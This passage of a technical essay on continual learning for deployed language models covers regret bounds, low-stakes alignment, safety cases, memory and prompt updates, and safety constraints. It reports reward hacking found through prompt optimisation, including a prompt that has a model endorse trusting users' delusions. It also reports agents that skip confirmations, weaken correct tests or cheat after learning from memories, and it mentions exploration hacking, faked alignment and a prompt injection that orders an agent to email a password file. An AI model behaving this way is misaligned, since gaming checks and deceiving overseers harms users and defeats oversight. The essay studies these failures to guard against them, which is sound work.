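Most of these results assume that the learner finds out exactly how far each choice exceeded the limit. A developer who estimates the assistant's compliance rate from a sample of requests gets only a noisy reading. Aggarwal proves that, with noisy readings like this, no algorithm can keep both regret and hard violation growing more slowly than $T$. The proof compares two situations that produce identical readings. In the first, the limit is fixed and the readings are noisy, so a cautious learner loses performance unnecessarily. In the second, the readings are exact but the limit keeps changing, so a less cautious learner repeatedly exceeds it. With noise of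 0.3 on a scale where constraint values run from −1 to 1, the larger of total regret and total hard violation is at least 500 over 10,000 rounds. Budget violation can still be controlled despite the noise, but it lets rounds under the limit offset rounds over it, which is not acceptable when the violations are harmful answers.

### Low-stakes alignment

If no single decision can do much damage, a developer may only need to limit the total damage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this idea in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) to isolate one part of the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

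In this definition, the stakes, $\rho$, are the largest difference that one output can make to expected utility if the system behaves well from then on. The delay, $k$, is the number of decisions that pass before training can incorporate new data. The goal is for total utility to be within order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ of what an aligned model would have achieved.

The developer can train the system on decisions that arise in use, so nobody has to foresee every difficult case. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly until further training corrects it, but the damage in the meantime is small because the stakes are low.

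To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at time $t$ and is aligned in all later decisions. Write $y_t$ for its actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned one. Once the system has given $y_t$, an aligned continuation is worth exactly $U_t(y_t)$, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. The total shortfall therefore splits into the losses from single decisions:

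$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right].$$

Suppose aligned behaviour throughout would be worth 100. If one bad answer lowers the best value still achievable to 98 and another lowers it to 97, the losses of 2 and 1 add up to the whole shortfall of 3. Online gradient descent limits this kind of sum when the losses are convex. Continued training would then be enough to limit the shortfall, given good feedback on each decision.

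The bound is too loose to be useful when applied literally to the invented assistant. With five-hour updates, $k$ is about 20,800, and over 90 days $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is about 62 million $\rho$, although nine million decisions can lose at most 9 million $\rho$. Treating each five-hour cycle as a single round gives a tighter bound. There are 432 rounds, each with stakes of $k\rho$, so the bound is roughly $k\rho\sqrt{432}$, or 433,000 $\rho$, which is 5% of the worst possible loss. If the developer updates only once in 90 days, the same calculation gives 9 million $\rho$, which equals the worst possible loss and so guarantees nothing.

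*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI researcher that a company uses internally. It runs for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company resets after each run. Two copies of the model debate whether each answer or action is right, a simulated human judge decides, and the model keeps training on the verdicts during deployment. If this works, the error rate stays below a fixed level, and the isolation and resets keep the remaining errors from adding up to a disaster. The finished research paper could do more damage than a single step, so it has to pass several debates before anyone uses it.

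In this design, the stakes are low partly because of choices the developer made. The developer also partly determines the stakes for a coding assistant. If a programmer reads the assistant's proposed lines before accepting them, most of its mistakes do little harm. If it can delete a live database, a single mistake may cause serious damage.

The safety case requires feedback without large systematic errors and evidence that rules out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain high-reward behaviour during training so that training cannot reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out reliably and do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. They add that when stakes are high, continued training no longer supports the claim that behaviour will stay safe, and the developer needs guarantees that the model isn't merely pretending to be aligned.

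Christiano also warns that low stakes do not make a situation safe. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, conditions can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which looks alarming. Training would not correct this, because nobody would mark the pieces as mistakes. A later commenter on the post thought existing techniques had solved the low-stakes problem for practical purposes. Even if that is right, a developer still has to show that a given deployment has low stakes.

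### Four assumptions that deployed models strain

The theory assumes that the learner can recover from every mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what happens when it can't. The paper treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving all rounds is the product of the payoffs. In the earlier example, an average loss of 0.01 a round was a good result. If that loss is a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds, the chance of surviving them all is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$.

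The obvious remedy is to let the system ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a system must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. They also show that the total added risk and the rate of asking both fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same rule of acting alone in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones. A coding assistant could follow this rule by asking the user before it deletes a database. If the user requests malware, however, the user can't serve as the mentor, and the assistant would have to ask someone who works for the developer.

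Feedback may also come late or be wrong. If people discover a security flaw in the assistant's code after six months, it has handled another 18 million interactions by then. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true utilities, since some consequences take years to appear, and settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation. Systematic errors are a bigger problem than random ones because they accumulate, while random errors tend to cancel out during training. If the feedback makes a bad kind of answer look better than it is by 0.05 in every round, the hidden loss after 10,000 rounds can reach 500, five times the regret bound of 100. The algorithm's measured regret may still be low, because the measurement contains the same error.

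The proof also assumes convex losses, which neural networks lack. Without convexity, a step against the gradient may lead away from the best weights, and the proof's central inequality fails. Christiano concedes this but argues heuristically that imperfect training handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The experiments Christiano knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this view, though the post doesn't name any. The argument makes it plausible that training works about as well online as offline. It is less reassuring for a developer deciding whether to deploy at all, because the best learnable model may still do worse than the programmers would have done without it.

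Finally, the system may influence its own feedback, as when the assistant makes a software library more common by recommending it. Regret compares the learner with a fixed choice on the sequence of situations that actually occurred and, as Aggarwal notes, does not account for how events would have unfolded under that choice. Once most users depend on the library, it is the best answer to their requests and the assistant's regret is zero, even if a different library would have served everyone better from the start. Christiano's $U_t$ would count the difference because it includes later consequences. A developer who measures only whether users accept suggestions does not have $U_t$, and models that shape their own data in this way can drift without any sign in their regret.

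### How much harm a fault does before its repair

Suppose a fault makes an additional 0.1% of the invented assistant's answers harmful. At 100,000 interactions a day, that is 100 more harmful answers daily. If the next update removes the fault, users receive about 21 of these answers over a five-hour update cycle and 3,000 over a 30-day cycle.

This favours fast updates when the fault comes from outside the updates, such as from a new kind of harmful request. But updates can also introduce faults, and a fast cycle has more updates. Over 90 days there are 432 five-hour updates and three 30-day updates. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of introducing the fault and the next update always removes it, both systems produce 180 harmful answers on average. The five-hour system has 144 times as many faults on average, but each lasts 1/144 as long.

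The outcome depends on how quickly the developer finds faults and on whether smaller updates are safer. The table gives the expected number of harmful answers in 90 days. Where risk is proportional to the amount learned, the 30-day update keeps its 1 in 50 risk and each five-hour update has 1/144 of that risk. Where finding a fault takes five days, the developer then repairs it immediately, outside the schedule if necessary.

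| When the fault ends | Risk of each update | Five-hour updates | 30-day updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the next update | Equal | 180 | 180 |
| At the next update | Proportional to learning | 1.25 | 180 |
| After five days | Equal | 4,320 | 30 |
| After five days | Proportional to learning | 30 | 30 |

Fast updates are clearly better only if each one is safer and the developer also finds faults within hours. Finding a fault this rare so quickly is hard. Reviewers who read 500 random answers from the faulty version would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the extra harmful ones. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,000 answers for every five-hour update. Methods that keep each update within set limits can lower its risk, but they do not make faults easier to find.

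The calculation also weights all harmful answers equally. If the 21 from a five-hour cycle are clumsy pieces of code, users can replace them. But if they are programs that steal passwords, they stay in use even after the next update stops the assistant from writing more.

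## Choosing which part of the system may learn

The harm from a bad update depends partly on how quickly the developer can find and remove it, which is easier in text files than in weights. But weights can hold more, and a lesson stored in them works even when it isn't included in the model's context. The developer therefore has to decide which part of the system may change for each kind of lesson.

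### Five places to keep a lesson

The simplest place to store a lesson is a written note, such as "this project uses tabs", or a written skill, such as the steps for releasing a new version of a program. The software around the model puts the relevant notes and skills into the context window. Lessons can also go into the system prompt, the text the model receives before every conversation. A third option is a guard, a separate model that checks the main model's actions before they happen. Developers often combine a guard with written rules about which actions need permission.

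An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The common design is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, the adapter holds 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly. Finally, the developer can train all the weights instead.

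| Where the lesson is | Making an update | Reading it | Undoing it | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and skills | The assistant writes a line after a task | Open the file | Delete the line and any later notes based on it | One user, a team or everyone |
| System prompt | A person or another model rewrites the text | Read the prompt | Restore the earlier text | Everyone whose assistant uses that prompt |
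| Guard and rules | People or models edit the rules, and training changes the guard | Read the rules, test the guard | Restore the earlier rules or guard | Usually everyone |
| Adapter | Training | Test the model with and without it | Remove the adapter | One customer or everyone |
| All weights | Training | Test the new checkpoint against the old one | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Everyone who uses that checkpoint |

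Adapters seem almost as easy to undo as notes, but an adapter can only be undone as a whole. If the invented assistant has learned 200 useful things and one harmful one in the same adapter, removing the adapter removes all 201. To keep the 200, the developer has to identify the examples that taught the harmful lesson and train a new adapter without them.

### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence of posts on continual learning for language-model agents, classifies updates by whether they are bounded and whether they are legible. Updates are unbounded if they can move a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested before release. They are legible if people can read what the system has learned, and opaque if they can't. Both properties are matters of degree, and neither implies the other. For example,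 an adapter that training keeps close to the original model is bounded but opaque, while a file of notes that can grow without limit is legible but has no clear bound.

According to the post, all the risks it discusses are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and opaque. A developer can choose training examples that avoid teaching bad habits before release, but afterwards the examples come from the system's job, and some jobs reward the wrong thing. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. If the system stores its lessons as text, a person or a monitoring model can notice a worrying change in its goals and intervene. A filter can check what the system kept as well as what it encountered, and the developer can remove the memories if the system's behaviour has moved too far from the tested checkpoint.

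For these reasons the authors prefer text, and they hope that AI companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the public. They are cautiously optimistic that ordinary pre-release tests will be enough for text-based systems with tight enough bounds. These are arguments rather than experimental results. The authors also accept that people may learn to interpret some weight changes.

A useful bound has to limit the change in behaviour, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a small open model directly. The small model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, although the edit changed only about 0.016% of its weights (roughly 128,000 of 800 million). When Fan and colleagues, whose self-editing model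 was discussed earlier, overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-weight model with strong noise, its accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero. A rule that an update may change at most 0.1% of the weights would have allowed both edits.

### Learning a better system prompt

Reinforcement learning normally updates a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used the same kind of reward to improve a system prompt instead. In their method, GEPA, one model (the executor) does the tasks, and a stronger model (the optimiser) rewrites the executor's instructions. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model.

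1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only one.
2. The executor tries ten tasks with this prompt, and each attempt earns a reward.
3. The optimiser reads the prompt, the attempts and the rewards, and writes a new prompt.
4. The executor repeats the ten tasks with the new prompt. If the average reward rises, GEPA scores the prompt on 50 other tasks and adds it to the pool.

GEPA picks the next prompt to improve from those with the best score on at least one of the 50 tasks, favouring prompts that lead on many. A prompt with one unusual good idea can therefore remain a candidate even if its average score is low. After about 1,000 scored attempts, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

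Biddulph and Carroll used flawed rewards to find out whether reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure) would be visible in the prompt. In one environment, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by choosing that answer. In another, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and the model earned its reward by agreeing with users who trusted AI blindly and giving sensible answers to sceptics. In the third, a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution, although honest criticism could lead the automatic grader to mark the solution down.

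The optimised prompts usually described the hack openly. One prompt for the second environment divided users into believers and sceptics and forbade the model to cast doubt on the believers' ideas, which anyone who read it would see as a problem. With this prompt, the executor agreed with the delusions of trusting users 92% of the time.

Biddulph and Carroll also trained adapters on the same rewards by reinforcement learning. These models learned to hack too, but their written reasoning mentioned it less often. The gap was widest in the word puzzle. Among systems that hacked more than 60% of the time, a monitor that read the trained models' reasoning recognised 1% of the hacks. A monitor that read the optimised prompts recognised 93% if the optimiser had been told to look for hacks, and 32% if it had not. The 32% figure is more relevant to a live system, because its developer would be unlikely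 to tell the optimiser to look for hacks, but it comes from a single run.

Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the harmful instructions, with no retraining. In one prompt about delusions, this removed the special treatment of trusting users and left an instruction to reject delusions kindly, which now applied to everyone. Across the three environments, hacking fell and the score on what the researchers actually wanted rose. However, they had told the editing model which hack to remove, which a developer could not do for an unknown hack. Some edited prompts also kept traces of the hack. One still described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and this phrase alone made the executor copy the planted answers more often.

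These results also show that readable text can change behaviour drastically. A 742-character prompt made the executor give the planted wrong answer on 98% of the questions that included a hint, so limiting a prompt's length does not limit its effect on behaviour. The developer's protection is the ability to read the prompt and restore the old version.

In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt fully matched the performance of reinforcement learning. A single prompt can hold only a limited amount, and GEPA makes a few large changes where training makes many small ones. When the optimiser could also see answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the final reward in the word puzzle rose by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this requires the weight training that the prompt was meant to replace. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many attempts by the executor,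 however, so prompt optimisation may suit a developer with little data.

Written instructions also work only if the model follows them. In one version of the hinted questions, the user's message contradicted the system prompt, and the executor often followed the user. Deleting the contradictory line raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.87. A prompt records only what the search added. In an earlier version of the word puzzle, the executor rarely criticised itself whatever its prompt contained, so the fault could occur without any instruction for it in the optimised prompts. A harmless-looking prompt is therefore no evidence that the model's weights are free of faults. Biddulph and Carroll tested only one executor, on hacks simple enough to need no reasoning. They expect reading the prompt to have a smaller advantage over reading the model's reasoning when a hack is complicated.

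### Fast rules and a slow guard

Safety rules can change quickly without any change to the model that does the work. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that model fixed and updates the safety system around it. The system's written part changes after every task, while its guard, a model with four billion weights, changes only after hundreds of tasks.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to email a password file, and obeys it. After the task, feedback marks the outcome as unsafe. SafeCoEvo turns this feedback into a general lesson and stores it in one of five written components. These hold safety principles, memories that feedback has confirmed, procedures for recurring dangers, permissions for high-risk actions, and rules on how to act on the guard's verdicts. SafeCoEvo leaves out task names and exact examples so that the lesson can apply elsewhere,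 and the lesson is available for the next task.

SafeCoEvo also records each of the guard's verdicts with the situation, the proposed action and whether the action proved unsafe. After 512 tasks, reinforcement learning on these records updates the guard's weights. Training penalizes missed dangers more than false alarms, but it still penalizes false alarms so that the guard can't score well by blocking everything. A further penalty helps keep the guard close to its original version.

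Cheng and colleagues use both speeds because written rules accumulate and start to overlap or conflict, and training can move their content into the guard. Training a small guard also takes less compute than retraining the main model, and it cannot damage the main model's skills. The table shows results on a sequence of 1,024 tasks, during which the system learned, and on 300 new tasks with learning turned off.

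| Safety system | Unsafe, in sequence | Completed, in sequence | Unsafe, new tasks | Completed, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% | 74.7% | 18.7% |
| Fixed guard only | 28.1% | 26.8% | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| Changing rules, fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% | 7.7% | 80.0% |
| Changing rules, guard trained once | 14.0% | 76.1% | 7.7% | 81.3% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the written rules. Training the guard cut unsafe outcomes by another four percentage points in the sequence, but the first round of training made no difference to safety on the new tasks. A second round lowered the unsafe share there from 7.7% to 5.7%, or about six tasks in 300. With a different guard model, changing the rules reduced unsafe outcomes on the new tasks from 39.7% to 7.3%, and training the guard then reduced them only to 7.0%. A developer who can make only one kind of update should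 therefore update the rules.

These results depend on accurate feedback. After every task, the benchmark reported whether the outcome was unsafe. Users who ask the invented assistant for malware would not provide this feedback. If the feedback were misleading, the same mechanism could write a bad rule after one task and apply it to the next.

### Whether text can hold everything worth learning

The case for learning through text assumes that text can record what the system needs to learn. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects this assumption for open-ended learning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Byrnes argues that a network with fixed weights can choose only among hypotheses it can already represent, so more context will not help if the right one is far outside that set. Byrnes concludes that language models with fixed weights, sealed off from people for the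 equivalent of a century, could not keep inventing new fields of science, however long their context windows were. Byrnes does not claim that changing the weights would be enough, and leaves open whether a training loop built around a language model could learn in this way.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* is more favourable to text, arguing that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because updating weights during use tends either to cause catastrophic forgetting or to change very little. This claim is compatible with Byrnes's objection, since most practical work does not require a new field of science. The invented assistant can learn from a note that a library has renamed a function. Byrnes's doubt would apply if it had to learn a way of programming unlike anything in its training.

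There is some evidence that text is enough for ordinary work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave models with fixed weights an external memory built from verdicts on their work and later corrections. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as with a fixed collection of documents. The memory also led to success on 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The other 62 might need better feedback, a stronger model or changed weights, but the result doesn't show which. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes one loop that updates the stored knowledge and a slower one that adjusts how the system manages and uses it.

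The self-editing model of Fan and colleagues might seem to offer a third way, because it changes weights by reasoning instead of training. In one session, the model found that 80.5% of its practice answers ran out of space, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference in a late layer, which made it worse. It then moved to an early layer and removed 5% of one direction, $u$, from two weight matrices:

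$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W.$$

Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The much larger gain described earlier came from a later session's edit, which added 0.5 to a timing parameter in every layer of one type.

A person can write both edits on one line and reverse them, but their side effects are much harder to identify. When the model repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged, it correctly identified the faulty matrix but also changed 19 others. The full repair raised accuracy from zero to 33.0%, whereas the change to the faulty matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%. The model's tests compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, so they showed a large improvement but not that most of the changes were harmful.

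The experiment does not refute Byrnes either. On several problems the original model had already reached the right result and then repeated itself until it ran out of space, so at least part of the gain came from abilities already in the weights rather than new ideas.

For the invented assistant, the evidence favours using different parts of the system for different purposes. The assistant can keep a project's indentation style in a note, and its developer can keep the rule about deleting databases in written permissions. Fluency in a new programming language may take too much text to write down, so the developer can train it into the weights and test the new checkpoint before release.

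### How written lessons fail

An accurate note can cause harm when the assistant applies it in a different situation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) compared six leading models with and without memories of harmless earlier sessions. Agents that remembered users asking them to skip confirmation during minor coding chores also skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from sessions in which agents had properly repaired outdated tests later led them to weaken correct tests that had caught broken safeguards.

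The same notes made agents cheat more on a coding benchmark, and the increase was larger for the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models, so better models alone may not solve this problem. Sometimes the agent wrote too general a note, and sometimes it applied a note too widely, so checking notes only as the assistant writes them would miss some of these errors.

When memory is shared, it is harder to limit each note to the situations where it applies. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a shared memory can put a rule for repairing one kind of programming error into the prompts for unrelated errors. Each note should therefore include where it applies, for example "in this project, skip confirmation when reformatting files".

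A wrong note can also lead to later notes that seem to confirm it. Suppose the invented assistant wrongly records that a test is outdated. It weakens the test, the program passes, and the assistant records another success for the same approach. The weakened test can no longer reveal the fault, so nothing the assistant sees later contradicts the note. Deleting the original note would leave the later ones in place, along with the code the assistant wrote while following them.

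Text is also easy to copy, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as one way text may be more dangerous than weights. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, it can start new agents with the same lessons without stealing any weights. Agents can also pass goals to each other through shared files. Restoring the original agent's files does not remove copies stored elsewhere.

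Finally, legible updates protect users only if someone reads them. If one in a hundred of the invented assistant's 100,000 daily interactions leaves a 30-word note, the notes add up to 30,000 words a day, or about two hours of reading. If one in ten does, someone would have to read for 21 hours a day. Biddulph and Carroll could cut optimised prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward and the descriptions of hacks, but shortening each note would still leave thousands to read. An automatic monitor could check them all and pass the suspicious ones to people. It would have to assess each note together with the tasks where the assistant might use it, because "skip confirmation" is harmless in one project and dangerous in another.

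## Writing the constraints

Anyone who checks the invented assistant's notes or tests its weights needs to know what counts as unacceptable. The rule "The assistant must not help people steal passwords" is clear to a reader, but it doesn't specify anything a training process can measure. The developer has to turn the rule into numbers, and small differences in how they do so can let the assistant change a great deal without breaking any written limit.

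### From a requirement to a number

For the password rule, the developer could collect 2,000 harmful requests, have a judge decide whether the assistant complied with each, and set a limit of 1%. A sample gives only an estimate of the true rate, so the constraint also needs a level of confidence. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, write it as

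$$\Pr(g(\theta) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $g$ is the model's expected harm minus the tolerance, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of releasing a model whose expected harm exceeds the tolerance. The method reserves part of the data for a final safety test, which computes an upper bound on the expected harm. It returns the model only if this bound is within the tolerance.

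Suppose the assistant complies with 15 of the 2,000 requests. Its measured rate is 0.75%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.07%, so it fails. If it complies with only 10, the upper bound is 0.76%, and it passes.

A 5% chance of a wrong pass may be acceptable for one release, but the assistant has 432 updates in 90 days. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, the test could wrongly pass about 22 of them. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5%, the developer would have to limit the chance for each update to about 0.012%. The bound for 10 failures would then be 1.08%, and the version that passed before would fail. A developer who updates often therefore needs larger tests or a safer model to give the same assurance.

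### Five kinds of limit

A constraint can apply to the system's behavior, the model that results from its updates, or how it learns. In the table, $c$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, $A$ is the set of interactions the system may learn from, $t_k$ is the time of update $k$, and $a_k$ is 1 if the responsible person has approved that update.

| What the limit applies to | Formula | Example for the invented assistant |
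|---|---|---|
| Each output | $c(x_t, y_t) = 0$ for every $t$ | It never deletes a live database without the user's confirmation |
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[c(x, y)] \le d$ | It complies with at most 1% of harmful requests |
| Distance from the reference checkpoint | $D(\theta_t, \theta_0) \le \kappa$ | Its answers to a standard set of requests stay close to those of the tested version |
| Data | $(x_t, y_t, r_t) \in A$ | It learns only from users who have agreed and from code that passed its tests |
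| Pace and approval | $t_{k+1} - t_k \ge m$ and $a_k = 1$ | Updates are at least five hours apart, and a named person approves any change to permissions |

Limits on single outputs work best for actions that software can recognise. A program can detect a command that deletes a database and hold it until the user confirms. "Never write malware" is harder to enforce, because code that copies files to another computer may be meant for backup or for theft. A person or classifier has to judge which, and will sometimes be wrong, so in practice the absolute rule becomes a limit on the error rate.

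Limits on data apply before the system has learned anything. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested selecting examples by gradient size, which doesn't require anyone to judge what an example says. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. For 15,000 harmless examples, they measured the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly each example would change the original model's weights. They then trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. Before training, 2.1% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. The share rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with those near the median gradient size.

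The strongest examples were often tasks with very short answers, where the model would normally have written much more. A filter for dangerous content would have let them all through. The published rule keeps the 20% of each batch closest to the batch's median, so it admits examples even when every one has a strong pull. A developer whose model learns from live use could also reject any example whose pull exceeds a fixed limit.

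Limits on pace and approval also need a default for when an update isn't approved. If a candidate fails the safety test, Chittepu and colleagues' method returns "no solution found" and leaves the decision to a person, who may go back to the original model. It is usually sensible to keep the current checkpoint, unless the update was meant to repair a fault in it.

### The most reward within a safety budget

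A limit on average cost normally accompanies a goal, such as writing useful code. The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and these two determine the probabilities of the next state. For a language model, as *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. Each action earns a reward $r$ and may incur a cost $c$. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

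$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The number $\gamma$ is at most 1 and gives later steps less weight. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) calls $d$ the safety budget.

Suppose a cautious policy for the invented assistant earns a reward of 10 and makes 0.004 unconfirmed deletions per session on average. A bolder one earns 12 and makes 0.03. With a budget of $d = 0.01$, the bolder policy isn't allowed. But an assistant that uses it in a random 23% of sessions, and the cautious policy in the rest, averages 0.01 deletions and earns 10.46, which is better than always being cautious. Optimisation tends to use up the whole budget whenever riskier behaviour earns more reward. The developer should therefore set $d$ to a rate of harm they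 would accept in practice, and shouldn't expect the system to stay well below it.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a deletion at step 100 counts for only 37% as much as one at the start, although the user loses just as much. For sessions of limited length, the developer can avoid this by setting $\gamma$ to 1 in the cost.

Another problem is that harmless answers can offset dangerous ones when costs can be negative. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that Chittepu and colleagues build on, requires an average learned cost of at most zero, and harmless answers can score below zero. If 99 answers score −1 and one dangerous answer scores 90, the average is −0.09 and the model passes. Counting each answer as 0 or 1 prevents this. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* gives each kind of harm its own cost and limit, which also stops an improvement in one kind from offsetting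 a decline in another.

### Measuring the distance from the reference checkpoint

A limit on distance can cover changes that nobody thought to list. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

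It is zero if the two models behave identically on input $x$ and grows as they diverge. Developers usually average it over many inputs.

At release, the invented assistant chose tabs 20% of the time and spaces 80%. If it now chooses tabs 30% of the time, the divergence is

$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} = 0.122 - 0.093 \approx 0.028.$$

If its compliance with harmful requests has risen from 1% to 3%, the divergence on those requests is

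$$0.03 \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} = 0.033 - 0.020 = 0.013.$$

A KL divergence limit of 0.02 would block the change in indentation but allow harmful compliance to triple, because KL divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether the change matters.

Averaging over ordinary use makes this worse. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the assistant starts to comply with every harmful request. The divergence on those requests is $\ln 100$, or 4.6, but they add only 0.0046 to the average over all requests. The developer should therefore measure the divergence separately on safety-related inputs.

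*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does this with 500 examples, some of them harmful requests with correct refusals and the rest ordinary requests with helpful answers. It also puts the older model first in the formula, which gives 0.009 instead of 0.013 for the rise in compliance. This order penalises the new model most for no longer giving answers that the older one usually gave, such as refusals. In the paper's tests, it left the safety score 1.8 points higher than the opposite order did.

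### Why the reference has to stay fixed

The developer can also put a limit directly on a measured safety score, $S$. Guo and colleagues state the condition as

$$S(\theta_t) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\, S(\theta_0) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. What the score counts makes a large difference. If the invented assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, it may drop to 94.05%, which means that harmful compliance can rise almost sixfold, from 1% to 5.95%. The same 5% tolerance applied to the compliance rate would allow only 1.05%.

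The condition compares every version with $\theta_0$ so that small losses can't compound unchecked. Comparing each update with the checkpoint it replaces would isolate that update's effect, but it would limit only the loss from each step. If each update may lose 1% of the previous checkpoint's score, a model can pass every check and still fall to $0.99^n$ of its original score after $n$ updates, which is 37% after 100 updates and 1.3% after 432.

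Safety losses accumulate in practice. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, on five fields in turn and scored its safety by averaging results on refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost most of its score. With their own method, SafeAnchor, which restricts updates to directions in the weights that matter little for safety, it lost about two points per field.

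| After training on | Score, ordinary fine-tuning | Score, SafeAnchor | SafeAnchor compared with the previous version | SafeAnchor compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | | 100% |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 | 97.9% | 91.2% |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 | 97.8% | 89.3% |

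With a 5% tolerance on this score, all five SafeAnchor updates would pass if each version were compared with the one before, but the model would fail after the third update if it were compared with the original. SafeAnchor does include a check against the original, with a 5% tolerance, but that check measures only refusals on 200 requests, so it cannot detect a loss of truthfulness or a rise in bias.

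A fixed reference also makes slow drift easier to detect. If an assistant refuses 99% of 200 requests, the standard error of its refusal rate is 0.7 percentage points. A loss of 0.1 points per update is too small to detect between consecutive versions, but after 50 updates the refusal rate is five points below the reference.

Safety may also fall suddenly after a long period of steady scores. Earlier work found that an aligned model's weights lie in a region with sharp edges, outside which refusals collapse, so Bach and colleagues measure how much safety remains when they disturb the weights in 100 random directions. If this margin shrinks, the model is closer to an edge, even if it still refuses as often as before. Ideally, the loss of margin since $\theta_0$ would never exceed a set tolerance. But repeating the measurement throughout training would take too much compute, which is one reason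 they limit the data instead.

### When to renew the reference

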